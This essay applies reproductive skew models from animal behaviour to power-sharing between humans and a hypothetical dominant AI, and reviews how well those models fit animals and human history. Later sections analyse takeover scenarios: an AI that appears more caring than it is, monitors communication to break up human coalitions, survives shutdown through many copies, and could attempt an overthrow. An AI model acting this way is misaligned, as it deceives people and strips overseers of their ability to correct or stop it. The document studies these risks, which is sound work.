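# Limits of transferring reproductive skew models to relations between humans and AI

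## What do reproductive skew models say, and why apply them to AI?

Reproductive skew theory is a branch of behavioural ecology, the study of how evolution shapes animal behaviour. It is an attempt to explain why some groups of animals share reproduction fairly evenly while in others one animal produces almost all the young. Dwarf mongooses are near the unequal end, with the dominant female giving birth to nearly 90% of the pups, according to *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* (Olivier, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025). Biologists call the degree of inequality *reproductive skew*, and a group *despotic* when its strongest member takes nearly all of what there is to divide.

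A central question in reproductive skew theory is what limits how much one party takes when it becomes far stronger than the other. A strong animal that benefits from a weaker one's company has a reason to leave it enough to make it stay, and how much is enough depends on what the weaker animal could get elsewhere. People who worry about a future AI far more capable than its makers face a similar question, which is why the animal models look worth borrowing.

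### Two birds on one territory

Suppose two female birds share a territory. The stronger is called the *dominant* and the weaker the *subordinate*. Alone, the dominant would raise one brood in a season. The subordinate would first have to find a territory of her own, and free territories are scarce, so she would raise 0.4 of a brood on average. Together they raise two broods, because two birds guard and feed the young better than one.

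In this example, the dominant's *outside option*, what she would get by living alone, is a = 1. The subordinate's is x = 0.4, and their *joint output* is k = 2. The *surplus* is what the subordinate adds to the dominant's output, k − a, which here is one brood.

If the dominant takes both broods, the subordinate gets nothing by staying and 0.4 of a brood by leaving, so she leaves, and the dominant has one brood instead of two. If the dominant gives up 0.4 of a brood, the subordinate stays and the dominant has 1.6 for herself. Even a dominant who cares only about her own young therefore does best by sharing just enough to keep the subordinate.

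The biologist Sandra Vehrencamp gave this argument its mathematical form in *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983). In her model, dominants bias resources or reproduction in their own favour up to the limit that the subordinates' options outside the group set. Thirty years later Reeve and Shen (2013) still described the option to leave and reproduce elsewhere as the central idea. The model rests on six assumptions, which Summers lists in *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* (2005):

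1. There is a single dominant.
2. Average reproduction per member depends on the size of the group.
3. Dominating costs the dominant nothing.
4. The group produces the same total number of young whichever animal is dominant.
5. A subordinate can avoid exploitation only by leaving and breeding alone.
6. The cost of leaving depends on the cost of travel and on how many breeding sites are free, relative to the number of animals competing for them.

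Several of these assumptions strongly affect the results. Because dominating takes no effort or risk, the dominant can set her share without fighting for it. Because leaving is the only defence, the subordinate cannot strike, sabotage or gang up with others. Yet a 1993 survey of hunter-gatherer societies by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, which Summers cites, found people using ridicule, disobedience, expulsion and execution to hold down a would-be ruler. The number of dominants also affects the helper's share. *Reproductive sharing in animal societies* (Reeve, Emlen and Keller, 1998) describes a variant, the "bidding game", in which dominants from two or more groups compete for the same helper. A more productive helper ends up with a smaller share when there is one dominant, but a larger share when several compete.

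### The least that a subordinate will accept

The two birds may be sisters. Sisters share many genes, so each one's offspring also pass on genes that the other carries. *Relatedness*, written r, is the weight that one animal's reproduction carries in another's evolutionary payoff. It is 0 for strangers and 0.5 for full sisters in birds and mammals. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours an action if the change in the actor's own reproduction, plus r times the change in the relative's reproduction, is positive.

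Let p be the subordinate's share of the joint output. If she stays, she raises pk young herself, and the dominant raises (1 − p)k, which count for the subordinate at the discount r. If she leaves, she raises x, and the dominant, now alone, raises a, which counts at the same discount. Staying is at least as good as leaving when

pk + r(1 − p)k ≥ x + ra

Collecting the terms that contain p gives pk(1 − r) ≥ x − r(k − a). Dividing by k(1 − r) gives the smallest share that will keep her:

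p = [x − r(k − a)] / [k(1 − r)]

This share is the *staying incentive*. Reeve and colleagues give the same formula with *a* set to 1, and they credit the name to a 1993 paper by Kern Reeve and Francis Ratnieks. In a *concession model*, the dominant controls the division and gives the subordinate exactly this share. *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew within populations* (Magrath 1999) describes it as a bribe.

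For unrelated birds the formula simplifies to x/k, which is 0.4/2, or 20%. The absolute amount matters more than the percentage. The subordinate gets x, her outside option, however much the pair produces together. If joint output rose tenfold, from two broods to twenty, she would still get 0.4 of a brood, so her share would fall to 2% and the dominant would get all of the growth.

If the birds are full sisters, r = 0.5 and the top of the fraction becomes 0.4 − 0.5. This is negative, and a share cannot fall below zero, so the staying incentive is zero. A subordinate who stays and raises no young of her own still counts half of her sister's two broods, which makes 1.0. If she leaves, she has 0.4 of her own plus half of her sister's single brood, which makes 0.9. She therefore does better to stay and help, even with no share. With these numbers the dominant can take everything once r reaches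 0.4, and in general she can do so whenever x is no greater than r(k − a). Closer kinship leads to a more despotic division here because the subordinate already benefits from the dominant's young and so needs a smaller share of her own to stay.

The calculation also assumes that the dominant knows x, but a real bird cannot see which sites her partner has scouted. Olivier and colleagues extended the concession model to dominants who are unsure of a subordinate's quality, which in their model determines her outside option. The average concession was greatest when the dominant had imperfect information. A well-informed dominant concedes only the minimum needed to keep her partner, while a poorly informed one may concede more than necessary, or may offer too little and lose her partner. In most cases selection favoured dominants that found out more and subordinates that revealed less, even though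 this secrecy sometimes prevented a group from forming.

### The most that a dominant will tolerate

Control can also lie with the weaker bird. The dominant may be unable to stop the subordinate from laying eggs in the shared nest but able to drive her off the territory. The subordinate then lays as many eggs as she can without being evicted. Rufus Johnstone and Michael Cant built a model on this idea in 1999, which biologists call the *restraint model*.

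The derivation follows the same steps from the dominant's side. If she tolerates the subordinate, she has (1 − p)k young of her own plus the subordinate's pk at the discount r. If she evicts her, she has a of her own plus x at the discount. She tolerates the subordinate as long as

(1 − p)k + rpk ≥ a + rx

and solving for p gives the largest share that the subordinate can take before eviction pays:

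p = [k − a − rx] / [k(1 − r)]

For unrelated birds, this limit is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%, which leaves the dominant with the one brood she would have had alone. Between full sisters, it rises to 80%. Both figures assume that evicting the subordinate takes no time and risks no injury; otherwise, the subordinate could take more.

A group can last only if the least that the subordinate will accept is no more than the most that the dominant will tolerate. Setting the first formula at or below the second, and cancelling k(1 − r) from both sides, leaves x − r(k − a) ≤ k − a − rx. Moving the terms in r across gives x(1 + r) ≤ (k − a)(1 + r), and so

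k ≥ a + x

Relatedness drops out of the condition, so kin and strangers alike gain from a group only if together they produce at least as much as they would apart. In *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics* (2007), Buston, Reeve and colleagues derive the same condition for animals that leave, animals that evict, and pairs in which each tries to evict the other. (Their G, S and L are k, a and x here.) In *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, Nonacs (2019) states the counterpart for larger groups: if n animals together produce more than n times what a solitary animal produces, some unequal division leaves each of them better off than alone.

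The two birds produce 2 broods together and would produce 1.4 in total apart, so they gain 0.6 of a brood by living together. If they are unrelated, the dominant gets all of this gain under the concession model, and the subordinate gets all of it under the restraint model. Changing one number at a time in the two formulas shows how the limits move.

| Case (a = 1 throughout) | Least the subordinate accepts | Most the dominant tolerates |
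|---|---|---|
| Starting point: x = 0.4, k = 2, r = 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Better outside option: x = 0.8 | 40% | 50% |
| Worse outside option: x = 0.1 | 5% | 50% |
| Higher joint output: k = 4 | 10% | 75% |
| Lower joint output: k = 1.4 | 29% | 29% |
| Some kinship: r = 0.25 | 10% | 60% |
| Full sisters: r = 0.5 | 0% | 80% |

The two limits meet at a joint output of 1.4, where the birds do no better together than apart. If output falls any further, the group breaks up.

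### Fighting over the division

Besides threatening to leave, the subordinate could fight for the top position. Summers, following a 1994 review by Laurent Keller and Kern Reeve, distinguishes the staying incentive from the *peace incentive*, the reproduction that a dominant concedes so that the subordinate will not fight her. Its size depends on the subordinate's chance of winning a lethal fight without severe injury.

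Call that chance f. The loser dies and the winner breeds alone, so a fight gives the subordinate a with probability f, and with probability 1 − f it leaves her only the discounted value of the dominant's a. Weighing this gamble against peaceful membership, in the same way as before, gives

p = [fa(1 − r) − r(k − a)] / [k(1 − r)]

which for unrelated birds is just fa/k. A subordinate with an even chance would need 25% to keep the peace, more than the 20% that keeps her from leaving, and the dominant has to pay the larger of the two. A subordinate with one chance in ten would need 5%, and since she already gets 20% for staying, her threat to fight adds nothing. With these numbers fighting ability starts to matter only when f passes 0.4.

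Buston and colleagues looked at nonlethal contests, in which the loser ends up outside the territory, and asked when an animal should try to evict its partner instead of leaving quietly. If the fight itself does negligible harm to fitness, Hamilton's rule implies that the animal should try whenever the one that stays does better than the one that leaves, regardless of relatedness or the chance of winning. Clown anemonefish fit this prediction. Predators make life outside the territory almost worthless, and both dominants and subordinates use eviction, even though a subordinate's chance of success is close to zero.

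The older concession model has trouble here because it assumes that the subordinate considers only whether to leave. If either bird could raise one brood alone on the territory, a subordinate who could expect only 0.4 of a brood elsewhere ought to fight for it. Buston and colleagues show that the share she requires is then an average of what a successful evictor would need, weighted by her probability c of winning, and the ordinary staying incentive, weighted by 1 − c. For the unrelated birds, that share is 50% if she is sure to win, 35% at even odds and 23% if she has a one in ten chance. As her chance of winning approaches zero, the share returns to 20%, so a weaker party that cannot win a fight is protected only by its outside option.

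In all these calculations, one party sets the shares and the threats are not carried out. In *tug-of-war models*, neither bird controls the division. Both use effort to increase their own share, which leaves less for raising young and so reduces their joint output. The outcome depends mostly on how efficiently each bird turns effort into a larger share. Outside options have no direct effect on the division, and in Reeve and colleagues' version, which assumes a less efficient subordinate, relatedness makes almost no difference either.

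### Why the same change can help or hurt the weaker party

The concession model's formulas yield four predictions. Worse prospects outside the group lower the subordinate's share, because a smaller incentive is enough to keep her in it. A greater joint output also lowers her share, since the same incentive is a smaller part of a larger total. Weak fighters get a smaller share than strong ones when the peace incentive is the larger of the two incentives. Subordinates related to the dominant get a smaller share than unrelated ones.

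The restraint model reverses the prediction for output and relatedness, so the subordinate's share rises as either increases. Poor prospects outside the group also raise it if the animals are related, because evicting a sister then does more harm to her reproduction, which the dominant values, though less than her own. If the animals are unrelated, the subordinate's outside prospects don't affect the limit on her share, as the rows for x = 0.8 and x = 0.1 in the table show.

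Summers explains why the predictions are opposite. Whatever increases the dominant's benefit from the group also increases the subordinate's. A subordinate with more to lose by leaving will accept a smaller share of reproduction, and a dominant with more to lose by evicting the subordinate will let it take a larger one. This widens the range of workable divisions at both ends, and the party in control chooses the end that favors it.

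Buston and colleagues go further and argue that the disagreement is largely one of wording. They call whichever animal sets the shares "the allocator". In both models, the allocator's share rises with relatedness and joint output and falls as outside options improve. The predictions look opposed only because biologists track the subordinate's share, and the subordinate is the allocator in only one of the models. The argument is convincing algebraically, but somebody who wants to know whether a more productive partnership will help the weaker party must still find out who controls the division.

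In 2000, Johnstone combined the three models so that the concession formula sets the lower limit, the restraint formula sets the upper limit, and a tug-of-war determines the division between those limits. Field tests of all three models have given mixed results, and Nonacs rates the record of the whole family of models as poor. The formulas are therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting outcomes.

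### What the models offer for thinking about AI

Skew models have no term for a dominant's cruelty, whereas discussions of powerful AI often start by asking whether it would be hostile, indifferent or kind. In the example, the unrelated subordinate keeps 20% when her outside option is 0.4 and 5% when it is 0.1, although the dominant's disposition is the same in both cases. Summers cites a similar historical argument about ancient Egypt. Harsh country surrounded the Nile Valley, so people who wanted to escape a ruler had almost nowhere to go, and despotism could become extreme without the rulers being worse people than rulers elsewhere.

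Applied to AI, these models shift the question from motives to circumstances: how well humans could live without the AI, how much they add to what it can produce alone, whether they could still win a fight or at least make one damaging to the AI, and who sets the terms. The concession model also implies that if an AI controlled the division and humans could defend themselves only by withdrawing, even an enormous rise in joint output would not by itself improve the human position. Humans would receive the value of their outside option, as the unrelated bird does whether there are two broods or twenty. An AI that could estimate this value accurately would have no reason to give them more.

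All of this is extrapolation. Vehrencamp and her successors built the equations for animals under natural selection, and Summers extended the reasoning to chiefdoms and early states, where rulers and subjects still belonged to one species. The case for extending it further is perhaps strongest for *brain-like AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and the brain-like kind is a hypothetical version that would learn and be motivated by algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Humans have social drives, including a concern for status, that evolved in groups with dominants and subordinates. A machine with similarly designed motivation might have comparable drives, or its designers might leave them out. Even for this kind of AI, the animal models fit badly in four ways.

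In these models, animals divide offspring, and every payoff is a number of young. Both parties' payoffs are therefore measured in the same unit, which selection can maximise. An AI does not raise young, and the things that it and humans might both want, such as electricity, land, computing power or authority over decisions, are harder to combine into a single total than offspring are.

Dominance would also have a different origin in AI. A bird becomes dominant through size, age or early arrival, and natural selection has given her an interest in using that position. An AI would get its power from its capabilities and the access people give it, and whether it wanted to dominate anyone would depend on how they trained it. Vehrencamp assumed that a dominant animal loses nothing by dominating others, which is doubtful for birds. The assumption could be closer to the truth for a machine that can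 monitor everyone at once, but it could be badly wrong for one that depends on power stations run by people.

The formulas assume that either member can leave the group. A subordinate who leaves gets x, and the dominant does not stop her. Humans and an AI would share one planet, so it is unclear where humans could go, or what would stop the AI from lowering x. Humans and an AI may also not form a group in the models' sense. Once an AI produced as much alone as with human help, k would equal a, the surplus would be zero, and the condition k ≥ a + x would fail for any positive x.

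Finally, kinship has no direct counterpart. In the birds, a single number, r, measures how much each sister's young count for the other, and shared ancestry determines it. Humans and an AI share no genes. People might still care about an AI's welfare, or an AI about theirs, but nothing guarantees that the concern would be equal. In the concession model, the dominant can give the subordinate a smaller share of the reproduction because the subordinate cares about her, so it matters a good deal which party cares about the other.

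## How well have the models predicted, in animals and in people?

Reproductive skew models have a weak record in animals. They explain fairly well why some species or populations share reproduction more evenly than others, but they are bad at predicting how the members of a particular group will divide it. With a stronger record, they might have remained useful when adapted to machines.

### Wasps and the missing correlations

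*Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models* (Green, Cant and Field, 2014) lists only three studies of wasps and bees that live in small colonies in which skew rose with relatedness, as the concession model predicts, and seven that found no link. These insects ought to suit the models. In many species the females have no physically distinct castes, so a subordinate has the outside option of founding her own nest. The dominant is almost always on the nest, which should help her control who reproduces.

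Even results that support the models can be explained another way. In the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, the dominant's share of reproduction rose with relatedness and colony output, and was larger among late offspring than early ones. The researchers argued that nesting alone had become harder as the season went on, so dominants could offer subordinates a smaller incentive to stay. Critics replied that the subordinates might have grown weaker, which would let the dominant take a larger share in a tug-of-war.

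The missing correlations are not decisive either. In a 2009 review that Green and colleagues draw on, Jeremy Field and Michael Cant point out that samples were small and relatedness varied little between groups. Dominants might also set concessions by average relatedness, because they cannot tell close kin from distant kin. They would then be giving subordinates a share of reproduction in return for cooperation, much as the concession model describes, but groups of closer kin would show no higher skew. Green and colleagues themselves compared 60 nests, some with a parasitic wasp in charge and some without, and still found no sign of concessions.

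*The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* (Nonacs and Hager, 2011) reviews tests of the models in insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most examined whether the models' variables correlated with skew or aggression within a single population.

| Variable | Correlations tested | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 27 | 21 |
| Competitive ability | 18 | 13 |
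| Outside option or joint output | 18 | 15 |

The first row counts against the concession and restraint models, which both predict that relatedness matters. The other two rows are harder to interpret. If dominants simply concede shares, competitive ability should have no effect, so a defender of concession models can count the 13 null results as support. In the original tug-of-war models, there are no outside options and output does not affect the division, so a defender of those models can count the 15 null results in the other row. Much of the support for each kind of model is therefore the absence of an effect that the other kind predicts. Nonacs and Hager conclude that animals probably do not monitor any of these quantities to adjust their shares, and they reject all the current models as accounts of what happens within groups.

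A more direct test compares what subordinates get by staying with what they would get by leaving. Only four studies in the review did this, and in three, subordinates often received less than the minimum that should have made them stay. Some female acorn woodpeckers seemed to stay when they would have done better elsewhere. Paper wasps gained enough from nesting with full sisters to make staying worthwhile even without young of their own, but those nesting with cousins or unrelated wasps would have done better alone, and both are common in real groups.

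These results weaken the one protection that the concession model gives a subordinate, because real animals do stay when they get less than they could by leaving. People who depended on an AI might also stay if they underestimated how well they could manage without it.

The standard tug-of-war model predicts that two unrelated animals will waste exactly half of their potential output on competing with each other, and that the weaker one will always put in more effort. Nonacs and Hager consider these predictions plainly at odds with real groups. The predictions depend on the assumption that competitive strength rises in direct proportion to effort. Many of the results can reverse if a little effort achieves almost nothing and a moderate amount achieves a lot. A modeller who is free to choose the curve relating effort to strength could fit almost any data, and nobody knows the shape of that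 curve for humans competing with an AI.

### Why species fit better than groups

Comparisons between species give the models their best support. In 1995, Kern Reeve and Laurent Keller compared mother-daughter groups with groups of females from the same generation. A daughter who helps her mother raise full siblings passes on at least as many of her genes per offspring as she would by breeding, so under the concession model she needs little or no share of the group's breeding. A female who helps her sister raises nieces and nephews, who carry fewer of her genes, so she needs a larger share.

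Nonacs and Hager report that the data mostly fit the prediction. In 16 of 17 species of ants, bees and wasps, reproduction was at least as unequal in mother-daughter groups as in same-generation groups. In all 13 bird and mammal species known to breed only in mother-daughter groups, one individual did all the breeding. Group members shared reproduction in the two bird and mammal species known to breed only in same-generation groups.

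A weakness of such comparisons is that several things differ at once. After a severe drought, white-winged choughs, an Australian bird, lived in groups of less closely related birds and shared reproduction more evenly. The concession model predicts this from the drop in relatedness. But the drought also made it harder to breed independently, which should have made sharing less even.

An ant study suggests how a model can predict differences between populations but not how individuals behave. Queens of *Leptothorax acervorum* share reproduction more in populations where they are less related to each other. But within a population, the amount of sharing hardly varies and does not respond to changes in the environment. The populations probably differ genetically. If so, natural selection may have adapted each one to its average circumstances, without any queen adjusting her behaviour to the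 queens around her.

A relationship between humanity and a powerful AI would be a single case with no such history behind it. Predicting it would mean predicting what one dominant and one subordinate will do, which is where the models have done worst. They have done better with the looser prediction that the usual division will differ where circumstances differ.

### Would an AI fail to fit for the same reasons?

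Biologists have several suspicions about why the models fail, and an AI would share only some of the limitations that they blame.

Animals may not know who their relatives are. Paper wasp nestmates share a smell, which is a rough guide to kinship, but it is less certain that a wasp can tell which nestmates are her sisters. An AI has no relatives to recognise, so this error would not arise in the same form. But humans would have a similar problem judging how much an AI valued their welfare, and an AI that wanted their cooperation would have a reason to seem more caring than it was.

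Dominants may also know little about subordinates' outside options. Green and colleagues note that a wasp that rarely leaves the nest has few chances to learn where a subordinate could settle. In experiments with the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, researchers added breeding pots to give helpers an alternative, but the division of reproduction did not change. An AI with access to economic and agricultural records could estimate human prospects much better than a wasp can estimate her nestmate's. Its estimate might still be poor, because nobody has seen how people manage after withdrawing from an AI their economy depended on.

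Dominants may also lack the complete control that the concession model assumes. An AI would lack it too as long as people ran the power stations and data centres it needed. If machines under its control took over that work, the assumption would become more realistic. Summers describes a similar shift in human history, in which models with a fully controlling dominant became more appropriate as elites gained power over commoners.

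Even an animal that could calculate its best share of reproduction might gain little by doing so. In 2006, Nonacs compared hypothetical wasps that adjusted shares to relatedness with others that nested only with apparent full sisters and let one of them do all the breeding. The adjusting wasps always did better, but often by a trivial amount, perhaps too little for selection to favour a burdensome system for recognising kin. An AI that planned ahead could pursue a small advantage without selection first favouring that behaviour. But an AI that had learned habits of sharing in training might keep to them even when it would gain by taking more.

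Some subordinates stay in a group without reproducing because they may later inherit the nest. In models that Summers reviews, this prospect can hold a group together even when the dominant gives unrelated subordinates no share of reproduction. If an AI's likely successor were another AI, humans would have no comparable prospect, so they would have less reason than a subordinate wasp to tolerate a small share.

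Most of these suspected causes are limits on what animals can know and control. The concession model may therefore describe a capable AI better than it describes a wasp. This is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that the model works without those limits.

### From animals to people

Extending the theory from animals to human societies was a smaller step than extending it to AI, but it still required additions. Summers used skew models to help explain how fairly equal bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms and states over the past 10,000 years. He carried over four factors: obstacles to leaving, kinship, group productivity and relative fighting ability. Some of the history fits, since farming generally raised output and steep hereditary inequality was largely confined to settled farming societies. Other predictions remained untested. For example, skew models mostly predict more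 inequality among kin than among comparable strangers, but Summers found no study that had checked this within or between human societies.

His main additions were inheritance, weapons, warfare and exchange. Inheritance mattered because farmland, unlike a successful hunt, could pass from parent to child. Land was therefore worth defending across generations, and families that held it could feed and train soldiers.

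Summers, who develops the argument about weapons furthest, expects despotism to rise with the cost of arms and the training they require, because these determine how easily an elite can defeat everyone else. Chiefs in Bronze Age Denmark controlled both the trade in metal and the specialists who worked it, and their societies became steeply unequal. The hierarchy may have collapsed when bronze became more plentiful. Iron ore was easier to find, and cheap iron weapons made ancient Greece more equal. In medieval Europe, armoured cavalry gave nobles an enormous advantage over commoners. The English longbow could pierce armour at a distance, and its adoption coincided with greater rights for English peasants, until better armour restored the knights' advantage.

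Warfare and exchange can each increase or reduce rulers' power over their subjects. War strengthens rulers at first, because armies need a chain of command and people under threat are more willing to accept one. Once wars become large and frequent, rulers have to arm ordinary people and offer them more in return for fighting. Specialisation makes it easier for trained warriors to dominate farmers and builders, but experts with scarce skills can demand better terms. Money helps rulers hoard wealth, but can also help subjects take wealth with them when they flee.

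This flexibility makes the human version good at explaining events afterwards but poor at predicting them. The argument about weapons is more specific, but Summers acknowledges that researchers had not examined it in detail in many cultures. He cites a comparison of 50 societies in which political centralisation was correlated with professional soldiers and body armour. The correlation fits his argument but does not show which came first. Because the original models are about offspring, he also relies on a historical link between rulers' power and how many children they had.

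Two of his points are still useful for thinking about AI. The first is that a powerful technology can strengthen or weaken a hierarchy, depending on how many people can afford it and learn to use it. An AI that only a few organisations could run would resemble bronze, while one that anybody could run would be closer to iron. The second is that rulers made concessions to soldiers and specialists because they needed them. An AI that needed neither would not have that reason to make concessions.

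### How willing followers become trapped

It is hard to explain how the first despots gained power, because they would have needed force to impose themselves and nobody in an egalitarian band had enough of it. *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) offers a possible explanation. In its mathematical model, people live in groups on separate patches of land, and three traits evolve together: how much individuals prefer to have a leader, how much leaders keep for themselves, and how readily followers move away.

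Leadership begins voluntarily because a leader can raise output by coordinating work such as building an irrigation system. In the model described in Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014), groups with leaders grew to about twice the size of egalitarian ones. Followers also received more than they would have without a leader, even when the leader took much of the surplus.

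Powers and Lehmann explain that two developments then allow the leader to become a despot. The surplus lets groups with leaders grow until leaderless groups can no longer survive in the same area. Moving elsewhere is also hard, so followers cannot easily escape.

Followers can end up worse off than they were before they had a leader and still gain nothing by leaving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each person in a leaderless band has 1 unit of food, and that a group with a leader produces 2 units per follower. A leader who takes 40% leaves each follower 1.2 units, so followers gain by joining. If the leader took more than half, they would go back to the band. Once groups with leaders have filled the good land, a person living outside them may get only 0.4 units. The leader can then take 80%, leaving each follower 0.4 units, less than half of what they had in the band.

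The basic concession model treats the subordinate's outside option as fixed. Here it falls because the partnership succeeds, and no follower makes a mistake by joining. People might similarly adopt an AI because it made them better off, then gradually lose the skills, firms and institutions that had let them live without it. Their outside option would then fall even if the AI did nothing hostile.

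The model's historical support is indirect. Christopher Boehm, who surveyed hunter-gatherers, commented that archaeologists have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition but none of the transition itself. In Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, Powers gives a suggestive geographic comparison. Several early states arose in fertile valleys in Peru, where leaving meant crossing mountains, while the Amazon basin, where people could more easily find other land, stayed more egalitarian after farming began. He adds that democracies rarely produce despots because citizens can remove a leader, which protects followers even when they have nowhere to go.

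Leaders may also lose their position to rivals. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) model groups that have no leader, a succession of leaders, or one leader who stays in power for a long time. They connect the historical shifts between these arrangements to technologies such as food storage and weapons, which let one person control many resources.

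### Coalitions against a dominant

When Summers wrote in 2005, nobody had rigorously modelled how coalitions affect skew. That is a serious omission when the models are applied to humans. Boehm found sanctions against people who try to rule others among hunter-gatherers in Australia, North America, Africa and Asia. In his account, the members of a band act together to dominate anyone who tries to rule them.

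The biologist Paul Bingham argued in 1999 that projectile weapons made this possible. Attacking a strong man at close quarters is dangerous, and the attacker bears the risk while everyone else shares the benefit. Spears and other projectiles let many people attack at once, which shortens the fight and spreads the danger of retaliation. If the risk to each attacker is small enough, each can gain more than he loses by joining in.

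If allies raised the unrelated subordinate bird's chance of winning a fight from 10% to 80%, her peace incentive would rise from 5% to 40%, twice what it takes to keep her from leaving. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes two animals and leaves out how the allies would divide what they won.

Easily obtained weapons are only one of several explanations for equality among foragers. *The economics of early inequality* lists others that anthropologists have offered, including simple tools, open access to natural resources, and limits on storage and personal possessions. These conditions leave a would-be ruler little to seize, so weapons may explain less of the equality than Bingham claims.

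Communication may matter as much as force. In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, Calmettes and Weiss (2017) model a population whose members want to dominate others and resent being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, they share their resentment through gossip and form coalitions, until a coalition of the whole population suddenly takes over from the individual at the top. Selfish individuals could therefore produce an egalitarian society, though a model cannot show that early humans did so.

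A human coalition that wanted to restrain an AI would need a communication channel that the AI could not control. A would-be chief cannot listen to every conversation in the camp, but an AI that carried or monitored most human communication could identify organisers early or turn them against one another.

The coalition would also need a weapon that, like the spear, its members could use with little harm to themselves. Cutting off electricity, withdrawing access to computers and refusing to maintain equipment might all work if people still controlled these things. But if hospitals and food supplies depended on the AI, shutting it down could hurt the attackers more than their target. Killing a would-be ruler ends his attempt, but an AI might be running in many places, and people would have to stop enough copies at once.

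Members would also have to resist separate deals. Summers describes powerful families making alliances with weaker ones, and even with commoners, to hold off their rivals. An AI could favour some governments or companies in return for their support. Competition among AIs could also help humans, because the AIs might need human allies and have to offer them better terms.

In Powers and Lehmann's model, followers accept a leader while doing so benefits them, and by the time the terms worsen they no longer have an alternative. People who relied on a coalition to restrain an AI would have to maintain their means of stopping it through the years when it was treating them well, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

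## If not offspring, what would humans and an AI be dividing?

In reproductive skew theory, offspring are a common unit for both parties, so biologists can count the young that two birds raise and calculate each bird's share.

An animal also always benefits from leaving more surviving offspring, because selection depends on relative success. A bird's genes become more common only if she leaves more surviving young than the average bird. Two chicks a year is enough where the average is one, but not where it is three. In the basic models, a tenth chick is worth exactly as much as a first.

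None of this has to hold for an AI. It might have goals it could finish, or goals that can't be measured in the same unit as human goals, and it might not care how much anyone else had. How much of the theory carries over depends on what replaces offspring.

### Substitutes for offspring

Electricity and computing power are the simplest substitutes for offspring. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever uses it, so kilowatt-hours can be added up and divided into shares, and the formulas still give answers. But those answers are in kilowatt-hours, and a kilowatt-hour that helps keep a hospital open matters far more to people than one that heats a swimming pool.

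Influence over decisions is different because one party's gain is usually the other's loss. If an AI settles 70% of the important decisions, humans settle 30%, and cooperation cannot raise the total above 100%. With no surplus to share, neither party has a reason to make concessions to keep the other in the group. The tug-of-war model, in which both parties waste effort competing for a larger share, fits better.

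Completed goals are the hardest to fit into the theory. Suppose that humans want to cure a disease and an AI wants to prove a theorem. A cure and a proof can't be added together, so there is no total to divide into shares and no skew to measure. Each party can still decide whether to stay or leave, because that only requires comparing what it would achieve by cooperating with what it would achieve alone. The goals also may not compete, since a proof is just as useful to one party after the other has read it.

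Humans and an AI can also trade if they have several things to divide. Suppose they share 100 plots of farmland and 100 plots of desert. Humans value a farm plot at 3 and a desert plot at 1, while the AI, which wants sites for solar panels, values a farm plot at 1 and a desert plot at 3. If they split both kinds of land equally, each values its holdings at 200. If humans take all the farmland and the AI takes all the desert, each values its holdings at 300. Two birds dividing chicks cannot both gain in this way, because one bird can only get more chicks if the other gets fewer.

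A dominant AI could use the same difference in tastes to give up less of what it values. If humans needed holdings they valued at 60 to stay, the AI could give them 20 farm plots, which it would value at only 20. If it gave them desert instead, they would need 60 plots, which it would value at 180. As in the concession model, humans would receive no more than their outside option, but the AI would have less reason to begrudge it.

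Money could restore a common currency, since each party can spend it on what it wants. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest paying AIs in money or computing time, because an AI could use either for almost any goal. They advise against paying in points that the developers control. An AI might value the points and still want real resources for something else. But money matters to an AI only while it needs things that other people own and cannot take them.

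### A tiny share of a much larger total

The unrelated subordinate bird had an outside option of 0.4 and received 20% of a joint output of 2. Suppose instead that the dominant is an AI that can produce a = 100 alone, that humans can still produce x = 0.4 without it, and that together they produce k = 100.5. The concession model again gives the subordinate, now humans, 0.4, which is 0.4% of the total, and the AI keeps the remaining 100.1. Humans receive the same amount as the bird did, even though the division is now about as despotic as it can be.

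Controlling the division would not help humans much in this case. Under the restraint model, they could take up to 0.5 before the AI did better without them, so control is worth only 0.1, compared with 0.6 in the birds' case. The parties can bargain only over the gain from cooperating, which can be tiny even when total output is enormous.

Humans' share could also fall while their standard of living rises. If humans had 4 units out of 4,000, they would have 0.1 percent of the total but ten times as much as before.

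Shares do matter for goods in fixed supply. Suppose 100 plots of land are for sale, and humans and the AI each spend half of what they have on them. If humans have 0.4 and the AI has 1.6, humans can buy 20 plots. If the AI has 100.1 instead, humans can buy less than half a plot. Factories can make more clothes or medicine when demand rises, but nobody can make much more land. If people needed land to support themselves without the AI, their outside option would fall too, as it did for the followers in Powers and Lehmann's model.

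Political influence raises a similar problem. Even without a vote, an AI with 250 times humanity's resources could outspend people on lobbying, advertising and legal advice. It could then seek changes to the rules on land or electricity that would reduce the amount humans had as well as their share.

An unrelated bird's threat to fight is worth fa, her chance of winning (f) multiplied by what the winner would have (a). If a increased from 1 to 100, a one in a hundred chance of winning would be worth 1 unit, more than the 0.4 that keeps her from leaving. Humans would not necessarily gain bargaining power in this way as an AI became more productive, because the formula assumes that the winner can produce as much as the loser did. Humans would probably win by switching the AI off, which would leave them with only what they could produce themselves. An AI that defeated humans might keep most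 of its productive capacity, so the peace incentive is better suited to an AI that threatens to fight than to humans who do.

### The price of peace

Suppose humans are still dominant and an AI could try to overthrow them. It would gain an amount *a* of resources with probability *f*. Otherwise, people would shut it down and it would get nothing. Economists call an AI *risk-neutral* if each unit of resources is worth as much to it as the one before. For a risk-neutral AI, an attempt is worth *fa* on average, so humans have to give it at least *fa* to prevent one.

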